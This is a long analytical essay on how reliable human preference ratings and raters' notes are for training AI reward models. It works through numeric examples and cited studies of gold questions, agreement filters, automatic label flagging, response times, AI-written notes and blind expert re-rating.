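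The closest evidence on how well models read such comments comes from research interviews. In *What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026), three people with experience of analysing interviews rated each of 100 passages on eight qualities, such as clarity and specificity, and so did GPT-5.4. The model's agreement with the people's median rating averaged 0.74 (Krippendorff's alpha), compared with about 0.70 among the people. The comparison slightly favours the model because a median is steadier than one person's rating, but this is still a good result.

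Ivey and colleagues then examined the five worst disagreements for each quality, 40 cases in all. In 10 of them, the interviewee had given a short reply such as "No. Not really", and the model rated these replies lower than people did on most qualities. In 19, the interviewee had used the language of their culture or job without explaining it, such as when Marines mentioned "EPWs" (enemy prisoners of war).

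Raters' notes are likely to contain many short remarks and a lot of specialist shorthand. A rater might admit to lacking expertise with just "not my field", and a pharmacist might write only "AF, 82F, 55 kg: 2.5 bd". Current models probably know medical shorthand better than Marine slang, so the short admissions are the bigger worry.

Raters also hint at doubt, as in "I'd go with A, I suppose". Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found that an AI judge handled implied meaning badly. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with maths teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the interpretations, and trained people scored a sample of 60.

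When an interviewer said "oh my god, that's a lot", one model inferred astonishment. Human raters gave that interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but Claude gave it the equivalent of 2 because the speaker had not explicitly said they were astonished. Claude also erred by being too generous, giving full marks to a model that had turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of extensive experience as an educator. Human raters gave that description 2.22.

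A reader with the first habit would miss the doubt in "I suppose". The second habit is worse because it could turn "yeah, dose ok" into a record that the rater had verified the dose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but Han and colleagues' examples show what a company should test for before relying on a model.

### How much an AI reader can improve the data

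Suppose a project has 1,000 ratings, 800 within the raters' competence and 200 outside it. If raters get 80% of the first group right and 45% of the second, then 640 + 90 = 730 ratings are correct, or 73%.

The company now has a model read the notes and remove ratings whose raters admit they were unqualified. The model catches 90% of the admissions but also wrongly removes 5% of the 800 sound ratings. If every unqualified rater admits it, the model removes 180 of the 200 bad ratings and 40 of the sound ones. Of the 780 left, 617 are correct, or 79%. If only half admit it, the model removes 90 bad ratings and the same 40 sound ones. On average, 657.5 of the remaining 870 are then correct, or just under 76%.

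| Unqualified ratings with an admission | Accuracy with this AI reader | Accuracy with a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| Half | 75.6% | 76.1% |
| All | 79.1% | 80.0% |

When half the unqualified raters admit they are unqualified, replacing the imperfect model that reads their notes with a perfect one adds only half a percentage point. Persuading the other half to admit it adds 3.5 points, even with the imperfect model. A company in this position should spend money on getting raters to admit ignorance before it buys a better model.

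The table assumes that raters who admit ignorance are wrong as often as those who don't. They may be wrong less often, because someone who knows enough to see the difficulty may also guess better. If the 100 who admit it are right 55% of the time and the 100 who don't are right 35% of the time, the average accuracy is still 45%, but removing the admitted cases raises overall accuracy only to 74.5%.

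Removing ratings also removes most of the comparisons about subjects like drug doses, but sending those comparisons to specialists keeps them in the data. If half of the raters judging outside their expertise admitted it in their notes, the AI reader would send specialists 130 comparisons, 40 of them needlessly. If the specialists judged 95% of the 130 correctly, the project would keep all 1,000 comparisons with an accuracy of about 78%.

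### Whether raters know what they don't know

In Kruger and Dunning's *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), the best-known study of this kind of self-knowledge, people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Part of that gap is a statistical effect, since people near the bottom have much more room to overestimate themselves than to underestimate. The result also concerns how people rank themselves against others, whereas a rater has to recognise when they can't answer a particular question.

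Denecke and Gabarron's study of chatbot health advice is closer to the rater's situation. When people failed to spot inaccurate advice, they rated it neutral about 45% of the time. If a neutral rating counts as admitting uncertainty, that is close to the "half" row of the table, though some people may have chosen neutral because they thought the advice was partly right.

Paid raters may be less willing to admit doubt. Denecke and Gabarron's participants faced no penalty for a neutral rating, while a rater with an accuracy target might reasonably fear that "I don't know" will count against them. Some raters would also have no doubt to report, such as those whose hurried search seemed to confirm Answer A's dose. In both cases, neither a person nor an AI reading the notes can find an admission that the rater didn't write.

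Some raters decline tasks when given the chance. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA's predecessor to the dataset described earlier, let raters skip tasks they felt unable to rate. Fewer than 10% of comparisons had under three usable ratings because raters had skipped them or rejected both answers. This figure doesn't measure how many raters should have skipped a task but didn't.

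A company can avoid part of the problem by having a model classify the prompt instead of the note. The model can recognise that a question about an anticoagulant for an 82-year-old needs a pharmacist, even if the rater doesn't admit to lacking the expertise to judge the answer.

### Splitting notes and comparing them with scores

Many notes cover several qualities. One rater quoted by Bell and colleagues labelled the parts of a note "Helpfulness" and "Clarity", and GPT-4.1 mini turned them into separate principles. When a note has no labels, the model has to separate the qualities itself. If it succeeds, the company can use a generalist's preference for one answer on clarity and tone while leaving correctness blank.

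In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba tested AI models on a related skill, judging whether an explanation is sound. They used 49 comparisons of chatbot answers, each with a rater's note and an explanation written by another AI model. In one version, the models judged the explanation unaided. In another, they extracted the main points from the note and the explanation, ignored minor quibbles, and measured the overlap.

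| Model | Right when judging unaided | Right when comparing main points with the rater's note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 73% |

The sample is tiny, but the improvement is large for every model. The results suggest that models can pick out the substance of a note fairly well, and that notes help even a strong model. However, the method treats the rater's note as the standard. If a generalist praises Answer A for its "correct dose" when the dose is wrong, an explanation that repeats the mistake will count as a match.

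Splitting a note into separate judgments won't help if the rater, like SummEval's crowd workers, formed only one overall opinion. A rater who trusts the dose in an answer because the answer sounds confident may write "accurate and reassuring", and a model would record separate judgments of accuracy and tone even though both came from the tone.

A model can also compare the note with the score. It can easily catch a rater who chose the wrong score by mistake, such as one who praises B throughout but selects "A is better". NVIDIA's notes open with a set phrase about which answer won, so even a simple program could catch this mistake there. It is much harder to tell whether the rater's reasons justify the score.

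Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tested three open-weight models on a similar problem in law. A legal expert read 30 sets of passages from ten human rights cases and judged whether each set was enough to conclude that a violation had occurred. Llama 3.1 was the best model, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 for agreement with the expert, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 0.05 to 0.71. All three models were old by 2026, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

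Even a perfect comparison of raters' notes with their scores would catch only inconsistencies between the two. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the rater who accepted invented statistics about open-access journals wrote a note that fully supported the score. A careful generalist who is wrong about a dose will usually be wrong in both the note and the score.

### Turning many notes into a few rules

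Companies may also want to know what raters want in general. Inverse Constitutional AI infers this from raters' choices alone, so the reasons it produces come from a model rather than from the raters. The model compares pairs of answers, proposes principles that might explain why people preferred one of them, such as "choose the more concise answer", and keeps those that best predict the recorded choices.

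Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that a model applying such principles predicted about 64.5% of new choices, where guessing would get 50%. When they instead counted how many principles favoured each answer, the result matched the model's prediction only 73% of the time. Rewriting the vaguer principles raised this agreement to 78%. Different models agreed on which answer a principle favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated readings by the same model.

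Principles can conflict, and a list of them doesn't show which matters more. "Give the correct dose" and "be warm and easy to follow" are both sensible, but they favour different apixaban answers. The result then depends on how the model applying the list weighs them, so the company may end up with that model's priorities while believing it has its raters'.

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) improved on the original method and produced readable principles, but adding them to a model's prompt did not clearly improve its performance on an instruction-following test. The evaluation was small, and the principles may be more useful for understanding a dataset than for improving a model.

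Bell and colleagues started from raters' written reasons instead. Of 51 people who compared their new list of principles with one from Inverse Constitutional AI, 41 preferred the new list for personal use. But half of the new list came from a separate survey about the values AI should follow, and the survey probably explains much of this preference. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new list, and those themes were much rarer in the raters' notes than in the survey. When other participants saw the principles one at a time, they had no significant preference for either set.

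OpenAI has tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts and explained their choices. In one approach, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought another model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher proposed the changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them.

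The researcher noticed that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, but the automated approach missed this. However, the automated approach could handle far more comments, and OpenAI expects the researcher-led approach to become impractical as the number of participants grows. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant, which would have been the most direct test of whether the models had interpreted their comments correctly.

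*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from the same participants, shows how a summary can lose a minority's warnings. Participants rated ready-made criteria for a good answer and could add their own. Models discarded unusable entries, such as "Yes" and "I like this", leaving around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Models and human reviewers then merged these into a short list for each prompt, usually of four criteria.

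For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion on the full list was to point out patriarchal power dynamics and possible drawbacks for women. The nearest equivalent on the short list was to mention how polygyny affects gender equality. The full list also included a request for Islamic context, which the short list omitted. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short lists often reflect the biases of the dominant views among participants.

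The short lists matched the crowd's average ranking of new answers on 76% of pairs, about the same as the full lists (75%). This suggests that the short lists kept common preferences. It is much weaker evidence that they kept a warning from one person in twenty, because losing it would barely change an average ranking.

The scoring for the full lists gives a fair amount of weight to criteria that only one person rated. Each criterion counts for its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If one pharmacist gives "halve the dose for this patient" a 10, it counts for 10. If 16 people give "sound reassuring" an average of 6, it counts for 6 × 2 = 12. Tone still counts for more than the dose, but the gap is much smaller than if everyone's ratings were added up, which would give 96 to 10.

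Cleaning the notes can also remove raters' admissions that they don't know something. A filter that removes "Yes" and "I like this" would probably also remove "no idea about the dose", which is useless as a criterion but important because it shows that the rater couldn't judge the dose. A company that wants both criteria and admissions should extract the admissions before it cleans the notes.

### Training on raters' reasons

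Training on notes gave disappointing results at first. In 2024 *HelpSteer2-Preference* trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write a rater's justification and then name the better answer. This model scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for the same model trained only to name the better answer and 94.1 for the paper's best conventional reward model.

The justifications slightly helped on difficult chat comparisons (82.2 with them, 80.0 without) but hurt on mathematics and code (84.9 against 90.9). The team warned that other data could give a different result, because the dataset had fewer than 7,000 general-purpose comparisons and the raters' notes were free-form.

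More recent methods use raters' notes to grade a model's reasons instead of having the model copy the notes. They train generative reward models, which write out a comparison of two answers before choosing one. Such a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons, because there are only two options. The Alibaba team checked models' reasons against the raters' notes and found that, when a model chose the same answer as the raters, its reasons were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

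The team therefore gave models an extra reward when their main points overlapped enough with the rater's. After about 70 training steps, this consistently beat rewarding the choice alone in tests on two small models.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, keep more of the detail in each note. A model turns the note into a list of key points and checks the reward model's explanation against each one. If *m* is the number of points the explanation gets right, *u* the number it omits and *e* the number it gets wrong, the explanation scores

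$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A pharmacist's note on the apixaban answers might yield three points: A's dose is too high, ibuprofen is unsafe, and only B warns against stopping suddenly. An explanation that mentions the ibuprofen risk, calls A's dose correct and omits the third point has *m* = *u* = *e* = 1 and scores 0.4, with the error lowering the score more than the omission.

Li and colleagues used 12,000 comparisons with notes to train a model to write such lists for another 48,000 without notes. Their reward models outperformed versions trained on choices alone and versions trained to imitate the notes across seven benchmarks. This is an advance on the 2024 result and a good reason to collect notes from specialists, since a few thousand careful notes from pharmacists could influence training on many more comparisons.

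Notes from generalists could spread just as far. In both methods, an explanation gets no reward unless the model also chooses the answer that raters preferred. If the label for the apixaban comparison favours A, a model that correctly explains the dosing error and chooses B gets a reward of zero. A model that chooses A and praises its clear headings gets the full reward for the choice, plus a bonus if the raters praised the headings too. The resulting reward model would make the same kind of errors as before and give more convincing explanations for them.

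Neither method uses a rater's admission that they couldn't check something. A note such as "Couldn't check the doses" gives no reason to prefer either answer, so it adds nothing to a list of key points. A company would have to handle such notes separately, for instance by giving those comparisons less weight.

### Notes that AI wrote

All of these uses depend on raters writing their own notes, but some raters secretly use AI, as Cox found among OpenAI's contractors. A rater who pastes in a chatbot's verdict can also paste in its reasons. The resulting note will probably be fluent and specific, with no mention that the rater couldn't judge the dose.

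An AI reader that favors form over meaning, as the judge in Han and colleagues' study did, could easily rate that note above "not medical, guessed". Polished wording is a poor guide to value even when the words are a person's own. Ivey and colleagues found that an interview answer's relevance to the research question strongly predicted whether it contributed to a study's findings, but how clearly the interviewee spoke did not.

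Checking such a note with AI may not expose the problem. If the chatbot wrongly states that 5 mg of apixaban suits everyone, and the company uses the same model to check the note against the score, the check will miss the error. The file will then contain a rating, a written reason and a successful check, all based on one model's error.

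## Checks that could detect unreliable ratings

Companies can't tell from a stored label why it is wrong, so they need other ways to distinguish the causes. Most of the available checks compare raters only with themselves or with each other. The table shows what each check can detect. Dishonesty here means secretly using a chatbot, clicking at random for the money, or sabotage.

| Check | Ignorance | Carelessness | Dishonesty | Shared misconception |
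|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions from the same field | Yes | Yes | Often | Yes, if experts set the answers |
| Repeated items | Only guessing | Yes | Random clicking | No |
| Agreement between raters | Only guessing | Yes | Random clicking | No |
| Automatic flagging of labels | Only guessing | Partly | Partly | No |
| Response time | No | Extreme haste | Sometimes | No |
| Changes over a shift or a month | No | Fatigue | No | No |
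| Detection of AI-written notes | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Blind expert re-rating | Yes | Yes | If the label is wrong | Yes |

### Gold questions

A gold question has a known answer and is mixed in with ordinary tasks. Suppose a company gives each rater 20 of them and sets the pass mark at 17. A rater who is right 90% of the time passes about 87% of the time, and one who is right 70% of the time passes about 11% of the time. The test is much less decisive for raters in between, and one who is right 80% of the time passes 41% of the time. It also fails about one good rater in eight, so failing is a better reason to retest a rater than to dismiss them.

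The test questions have to come from the field the rater is judging. Suppose a generalist is right on 95% of everyday comparisons and 45% of those about drug doses. This rater would pass a test of 20 everyday questions 98% of the time. If two of the 20 were about doses, the rater would still pass 90% of the time, more often than someone who is right 90% of the time on everything. If all 20 were about doses, the rater would pass about once in 3,600 attempts.

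Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tested whether gold questions predict how well people do on other items. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, who each picked the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the nine pairs were gold questions, and a bonus worth half the base pay depended on getting both right. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like all the others, while for the rest, the same two prompts ended with an instruction to select a particular response.

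| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, raters who passed | Accuracy on other items, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary task | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an obvious instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated the raters better, by 11 percentage points compared with 7. With 45 people in each half and seven scored comparisons per person, that difference could easily be chance. The experiment tested for carelessness, since recognising that a tip for bullying a classmate is unsafe takes attention more than expertise.

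Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest choosing test questions by having a reward model pick the comparisons it is most certain about. On most of six datasets, their reward model agreed with the recorded preference on more than 90% of the 10% of comparisons it was most certain about. This is an easy way to find clear cases in everyday subjects. In medicine, though, a reward model trained on generalists' labels might be extremely certain that the tidy Answer A is better, and the pharmacist would then fail the test. The team also suggests having experts screen the candidate questions, which I think is essential in specialist fields.

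They recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

### Paying for accuracy

Two 2025 papers, this one and *How Humans Help LLMs*, also study how to pay raters when the company can check only some of their work. In both models, the company announces a pay rule and the rater then decides how much care to take. The company sees only the results on *n* checked items, not how much care the rater took.

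A rater who is nearly sure to pass a pass-or-fail test can take a little less care at almost no risk. Raters therefore drift towards the pass mark, where the result remains uncertain even as *n* grows. If their behaviour stayed fixed, increasing *n* would very quickly make the result almost certain.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing bonus with one that rises in proportion to the rater's score. They calculated how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it saw the rater's care directly. For large *n*, the shortfall shrinks like this:

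$$\text{all-or-nothing: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \qquad\qquad \text{proportional: } \frac{1}{n}$$

Increasing the number of checked items from 25 to 100 reduces the shortfall to about 42% of its former size with the first bonus and to 25% with the second. No pay rule shrinks it at a faster rate than the proportional one. But the formulas leave out constants, so they don't show which bonus is better for a particular number of checks.

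In both models, accuracy depends on effort. A bonus can motivate a cardiologist to read the second half of an answer, but a generalist who doesn't know the dose of apixaban still won't know it, and may ask a chatbot to earn the bonus.

### Comparing a strong model with a weak one

Companies also collect preferences from ordinary users, for example when ChatGPT shows two answers and asks which is better. They can't insert gold questions into these conversations, because the users write the prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes taking one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one, then tracking how often each user prefers the stronger model's answer.

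If attentive people prefer the stronger model 70% of the time, a user who pays attention on half the comparisons and guesses on the rest should prefer it 60% of the time, and one who clicks at random should prefer it 50% of the time. The same check would work on paid raters, but stronger models also tend to write more polished answers, so a rater who always picks the more polished answer could look very attentive.

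The method also requires an estimate of how often attentive people prefer the stronger model. Cai and Li think a few tens of labels from engineers or language experts would be enough. That seems optimistic, because 40 labels would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Their main analysis also assumes that the stronger model wins equally often on everybody's prompts, which is doubtful if one user asks about recipes and another about anticoagulants.

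### Repeated and reworded items

A company can show a rater the same comparison twice, some time apart. If the rater judges a share *c* of comparisons carefully and guesses on the others, and careful judgements never change, the two labels should match with probability (1 + *c*)/2. A rater who judges 80% of comparisons carefully would give matching labels on 90% of repeats.

However, careful people also change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 68% of their choices after three days. The choices concerned their own preferences, so many participants probably just felt differently the second time, but by this formula they were guessing almost two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore add a term for honest changes of mind, but a company has to estimate the size of that term.

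Having raters judge some items twice is cheap because it requires no expert. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project.

They looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, one person rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of the same request. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

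It is less clear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. In the main results, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) are inconsistent, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) are. The paper doesn't reconcile the two figures.

A reworded pair might reveal a problem that an exact repeat misses, such as a generalist who always picks the tidier answer. The company could put Answer A's advice into a dense paragraph and Answer B's into a neat list, then show the pair again. Raters who had chosen by layout would switch, while those who had judged the advice would choose the same advice again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reworded pairs for a similar reason. They estimate that 1,000 pairs take two to four hours of skilled work, or at most about 14 seconds each, but a person would need much longer to rewrite medical answers without changing a dose or a warning.

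### What happens when a company removes inconsistent raters

The finding by Ghafouri and colleagues that removing inconsistent raters flipped 18.6% of harm verdicts deserves a closer look.

The study split the PluriHarms raters at the median into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. Together these are 18.7% of the 150 prompts, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons. If it does, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of verdicts. Drawing from a random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, but the study doesn't report how many.

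The 13-point difference in average ratings is between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The less consistent raters tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Careless raters may be more lenient, but the pattern could also come from how inconsistency was measured. The measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who gives a request for safety advice a 10 and a request for instructions a 95 therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 90, but may be reading more closely. A filter based on this measure could remove sincere raters who are more permissive or make finer distinctions.

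Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted which raters were inconsistent, so a company couldn't rely on these traits to screen them out when hiring.

### Agreement between raters

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is more popular. If two raters each choose the first answer 80% of the time at random, they will agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

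$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If these raters agree on 84% of comparisons, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

Kappa's correction for chance removes the agreement that independent guessing would produce, but not agreement that comes from a shared habit. If two generalists always choose the tidier answer, their kappa is 1, and a pharmacist who disagreed with them would look unreliable.

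Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested how often this kind of filter removes the wrong people. They needed datasets that still contained known spammers (raters whom earlier quality checks had identified as unreliable), and only two of the 22 they considered were suitable. In one, 123 people, including 19 spammers, judged the safety of chatbot conversations. In the other, 207 crowd workers, including 40 spammers, answered a survey about their work.

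The researchers scored each rater with three methods: average kappa with the other raters; MACE, which estimates how often a person gives the true answer instead of following a personal spamming pattern; and CrowdTruth, which measures agreement but makes allowances for ambiguous items. They then removed the lowest-scoring raters, a few at a time.

In the survey, no method classified people more accurately than a rule that removed nobody, which classifies 81% of them correctly. On the chatbot conversations, kappa and MACE beat that rule only when they removed fewer than 10% of the raters, and they did best at 2–4%. When more than about 5% were removed, the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters. CrowdTruth was especially likely to remove variety along with the spam.

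The reason is that real spammers were less random than the methods assumed. Most were indistinguishable from genuine raters, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always clicks the most popular answer agrees with the majority more often than a thoughtful dissenter does, so the filter removes the dissenter first.

These were questions of opinion, so they don't show how many pharmacists a filter would remove from medical data. But the filter can't distinguish a rater who disagrees because of an unusual opinion from one who disagrees because they know the right dose. I would use low agreement to choose comparisons for an expert to review, and I would be very reluctant to dismiss raters because of it.

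### Payments that compare raters

Peer prediction pays raters based on how well their answers agree when tasks have no known answers. Liu and colleagues cite several designs, including one by Dasgupta and Ghosh from 2013. In outline, that design pays two raters for agreeing on the same comparison and subtracts the rate at which their answers match on unrelated comparisons.

Suppose the better answer appears first half the time. Two honest raters who agree on 80% of shared comparisons, and whose answers match on 50% of unrelated ones, earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 units per task. Two people who always click the first answer agree every time on both shared and unrelated comparisons, so they earn nothing. Two people who click at random also earn nothing.

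Suppose both raters always choose the tidier answer, which appears first in half of the comparisons. They agree on every shared comparison, and their choices on unrelated comparisons match half the time, so they earn 0.5. Although the scheme discourages random clicking, it rewards this pair more for looking at the layout than it rewards the honest pair for thinking about the medicine.

Liu and colleagues give no test results for such payments. They doubt that existing methods suit preference data, because two careful raters can legitimately disagree.

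### Automatic flagging of suspect labels

Software can also look for labels that don't fit the rest of a dataset. Cleanlab, a widely used tool, compares each label with a model's prediction and flags labels to which the model assigns a low probability. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on five public datasets.

| Dataset | Who supplied the labels | Labels flagged |
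|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 47.8% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| UltraFeedback | An AI model | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |

The table gives a figure of 39% for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Pan and colleagues call the ratios estimates and write only that flagged labels "potentially" contain noise, so the figure does not establish that 39% of the labels are wrong. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 20–30% for the same dataset.

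A flag means that a model's prediction differs from the label, and the prediction may be wrong. Predictions from a model that had learned nothing would differ from about half of the labels in a balanced dataset, so SHP's 48% may reflect a weak model as much as bad labels. The low figures don't prove that the labels are good either, because if the other raters shared a misconception, a model could learn it and flag almost nothing except the label from the lone pharmacist who preferred Answer B.

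Some flagged comparisons are simply hard to judge. Zhang and colleagues tracked how well a reward model fitted each comparison during training and sorted the comparisons into three groups. The model fitted the labels easily in the robust group, kept getting them wrong in the non-robust group, and made fluctuating predictions in the ambiguous group. The team read the ambiguous comparisons and found many that people would struggle to decide.

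Flags can still be useful for training. The team trained chatbots using reward models built on different parts of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare their answers with reference answers. On helpfulness, the chatbot based on the robust comparisons won 41% of the time and lost 22%. The one based on the full dataset won 32% and lost 25%, and the one based on only the ambiguous comparisons won 25% and lost 47%. GPT-4's judgments may match some of the raters' tastes.

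A reward model that filters its own training data tends to keep data that agrees with its existing mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues trained two reward models that selected data for each other. With 40% of the labels flipped at random, this method scored 74.4% on RewardBench, compared with 67.6% for a single model filtering its own data. Two models can correct each other's accidental errors, but if both were trained on ratings from the same generalists, both will probably favor tidy answers.

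### Response time

Reading two 300-word answers at an ordinary pace takes more than two minutes. A rater who submits a detailed score after ten seconds hasn't read them, and a minimum time will catch that. Less extreme times are much harder to interpret.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, treat a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference, as psychologists often do. If one answer is plainly nonsense, a careful rater will reject it quickly. They warn that people read at different speeds and that complex tasks take longer, so their method ranks response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. It then trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice was quick.

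In simulations, this method matched ordinary training while using 61–83% of the data. The response times were simulated too, so the result shows what a company could gain if real times behave as the formulas assume. Raters can also be confident but wrong, so a generalist who instantly prefers the tidy Answer A would teach the reward model that A is much better even if it isn't.

Deadlines make the time spent on a rating an even less reliable signal. If a manager allows five minutes per task, a rating that took four and a half may mean that the rater was thinking hard, or that they left the task open while doing something else. Slow work also doesn't show that a rater knows the subject, because a generalist can spend all five minutes looking for the right dose without finding it.

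### Changes in a rater's state

A rater's judgment may get worse over the course of a day. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a way to look for such changes. They are particularly concerned that people who spend hours reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results.

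Suppose a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply. The share of all ratings that favor the comforting reply then rises by 3 points, and hiring more raters does not reduce this effect if the same proportion of ratings come from people under strain.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk divide 1,000 raters into groups of 200 and assume a correlation of 0.1 within each group. The usual correction for grouped data divides 1,000 by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, which leaves the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The correlation is illustrative and could be much lower in practice, but a company should still be wary of a tiny margin of error from thousands of people who work for the same vendor under the same instructions.

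An audit would check whether each rater's choices drift during a shift and whether many raters change at once, for instance after new instructions. It would need to account for changes in topic and in the models that wrote the answers, which would be much easier if prompts were assigned in random order. The audit could also detect a generalist who looks up doses early in the week but judges answers by their layout by Friday, though not one who never looks them up.

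Testing the reward model on other labels from the same raters wouldn't expose any of this, because those labels contain the same shift.

### Detecting AI-written ratings

The problem of raters using AI dates back to at least 2023, when Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* reported that many workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had started using AI to do their tasks.

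Contractors who review other people's work for OpenAI aren't allowed to run notes through AI detectors because, according to the internal document that Cox obtained, the detectors "are not reliable." Instead, reviewers judge the overall pattern, including repetitive words, too many dashes and very fast work. Reviewers also mustn't tell a contractor what made them suspicious, since that would make the next case easier to hide.

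Banning AI-text detectors is sensible when few notes are AI-written. Suppose raters used AI to write 50 of 1,000 notes, and a detector flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 40 AI-written notes and about 48 that raters wrote themselves. More than half of the flags would be wrong, and some raters could lose their jobs because of them.

Cox reports no detection rates, so it's unclear whether human reviewers do better or worse. One contractor said that when colleagues post an example in Slack and ask whether it's AI, the answer is usually yes. But people post examples they already find suspicious, and the answers are also opinions. Keeping the reasons secret also makes it hard for an honest contractor with a formal style to appeal.

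When a rater submits only a score, a reviewer has no writing to check for signs of AI use. The company could instead ask popular chatbots to rate the same comparisons and look for raters who agree with one of them unusually often, including on its mistakes. High agreement would justify only a closer look, since a generalist and a chatbot can both choose the same confident but wrong answer. Proof that a rater used AI also wouldn't show that the rating was wrong.

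### Blind expert re-rating

The most direct check is to have a specialist rejudge a random sample of finished comparisons in their field. The specialist shouldn't see the original score or note, because either could influence the verdict. In medicine, they should judge separately whether either answer contains a serious factual error and which answer they prefer overall. Experts often disagree about which answer they prefer, as those in MultiPref did on half of their comparisons. Factual errors can usually be confirmed by looking them up. For a question about apixaban, for example, the specialist can cite the drug's prescribing information.

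The sample can be surprisingly small. To estimate an error rate *e* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a company needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, e(1-e)}{m^2}$$

comparisons. The table assumes an error rate of around 30%, five minutes per comparison, and the lowest and highest advertised hourly rates for experts given earlier, $24 and $300.

| Margin of error | Comparisons needed | Cost at $24 an hour | Cost at $300 an hour |
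|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 81 | $162 | $2,025 |
| ±5 points | 323 | $646 | $8,075 |
| ±3 points | 897 | $1,794 | $22,425 |

A second specialist for each comparison would double the cost but help catch the first one's mistakes. Even at the higher rate, auditing ten fields to within five points with two specialists per comparison would cost about $160,000. That's a lot for a university but very little for a company that spends billions on training models.

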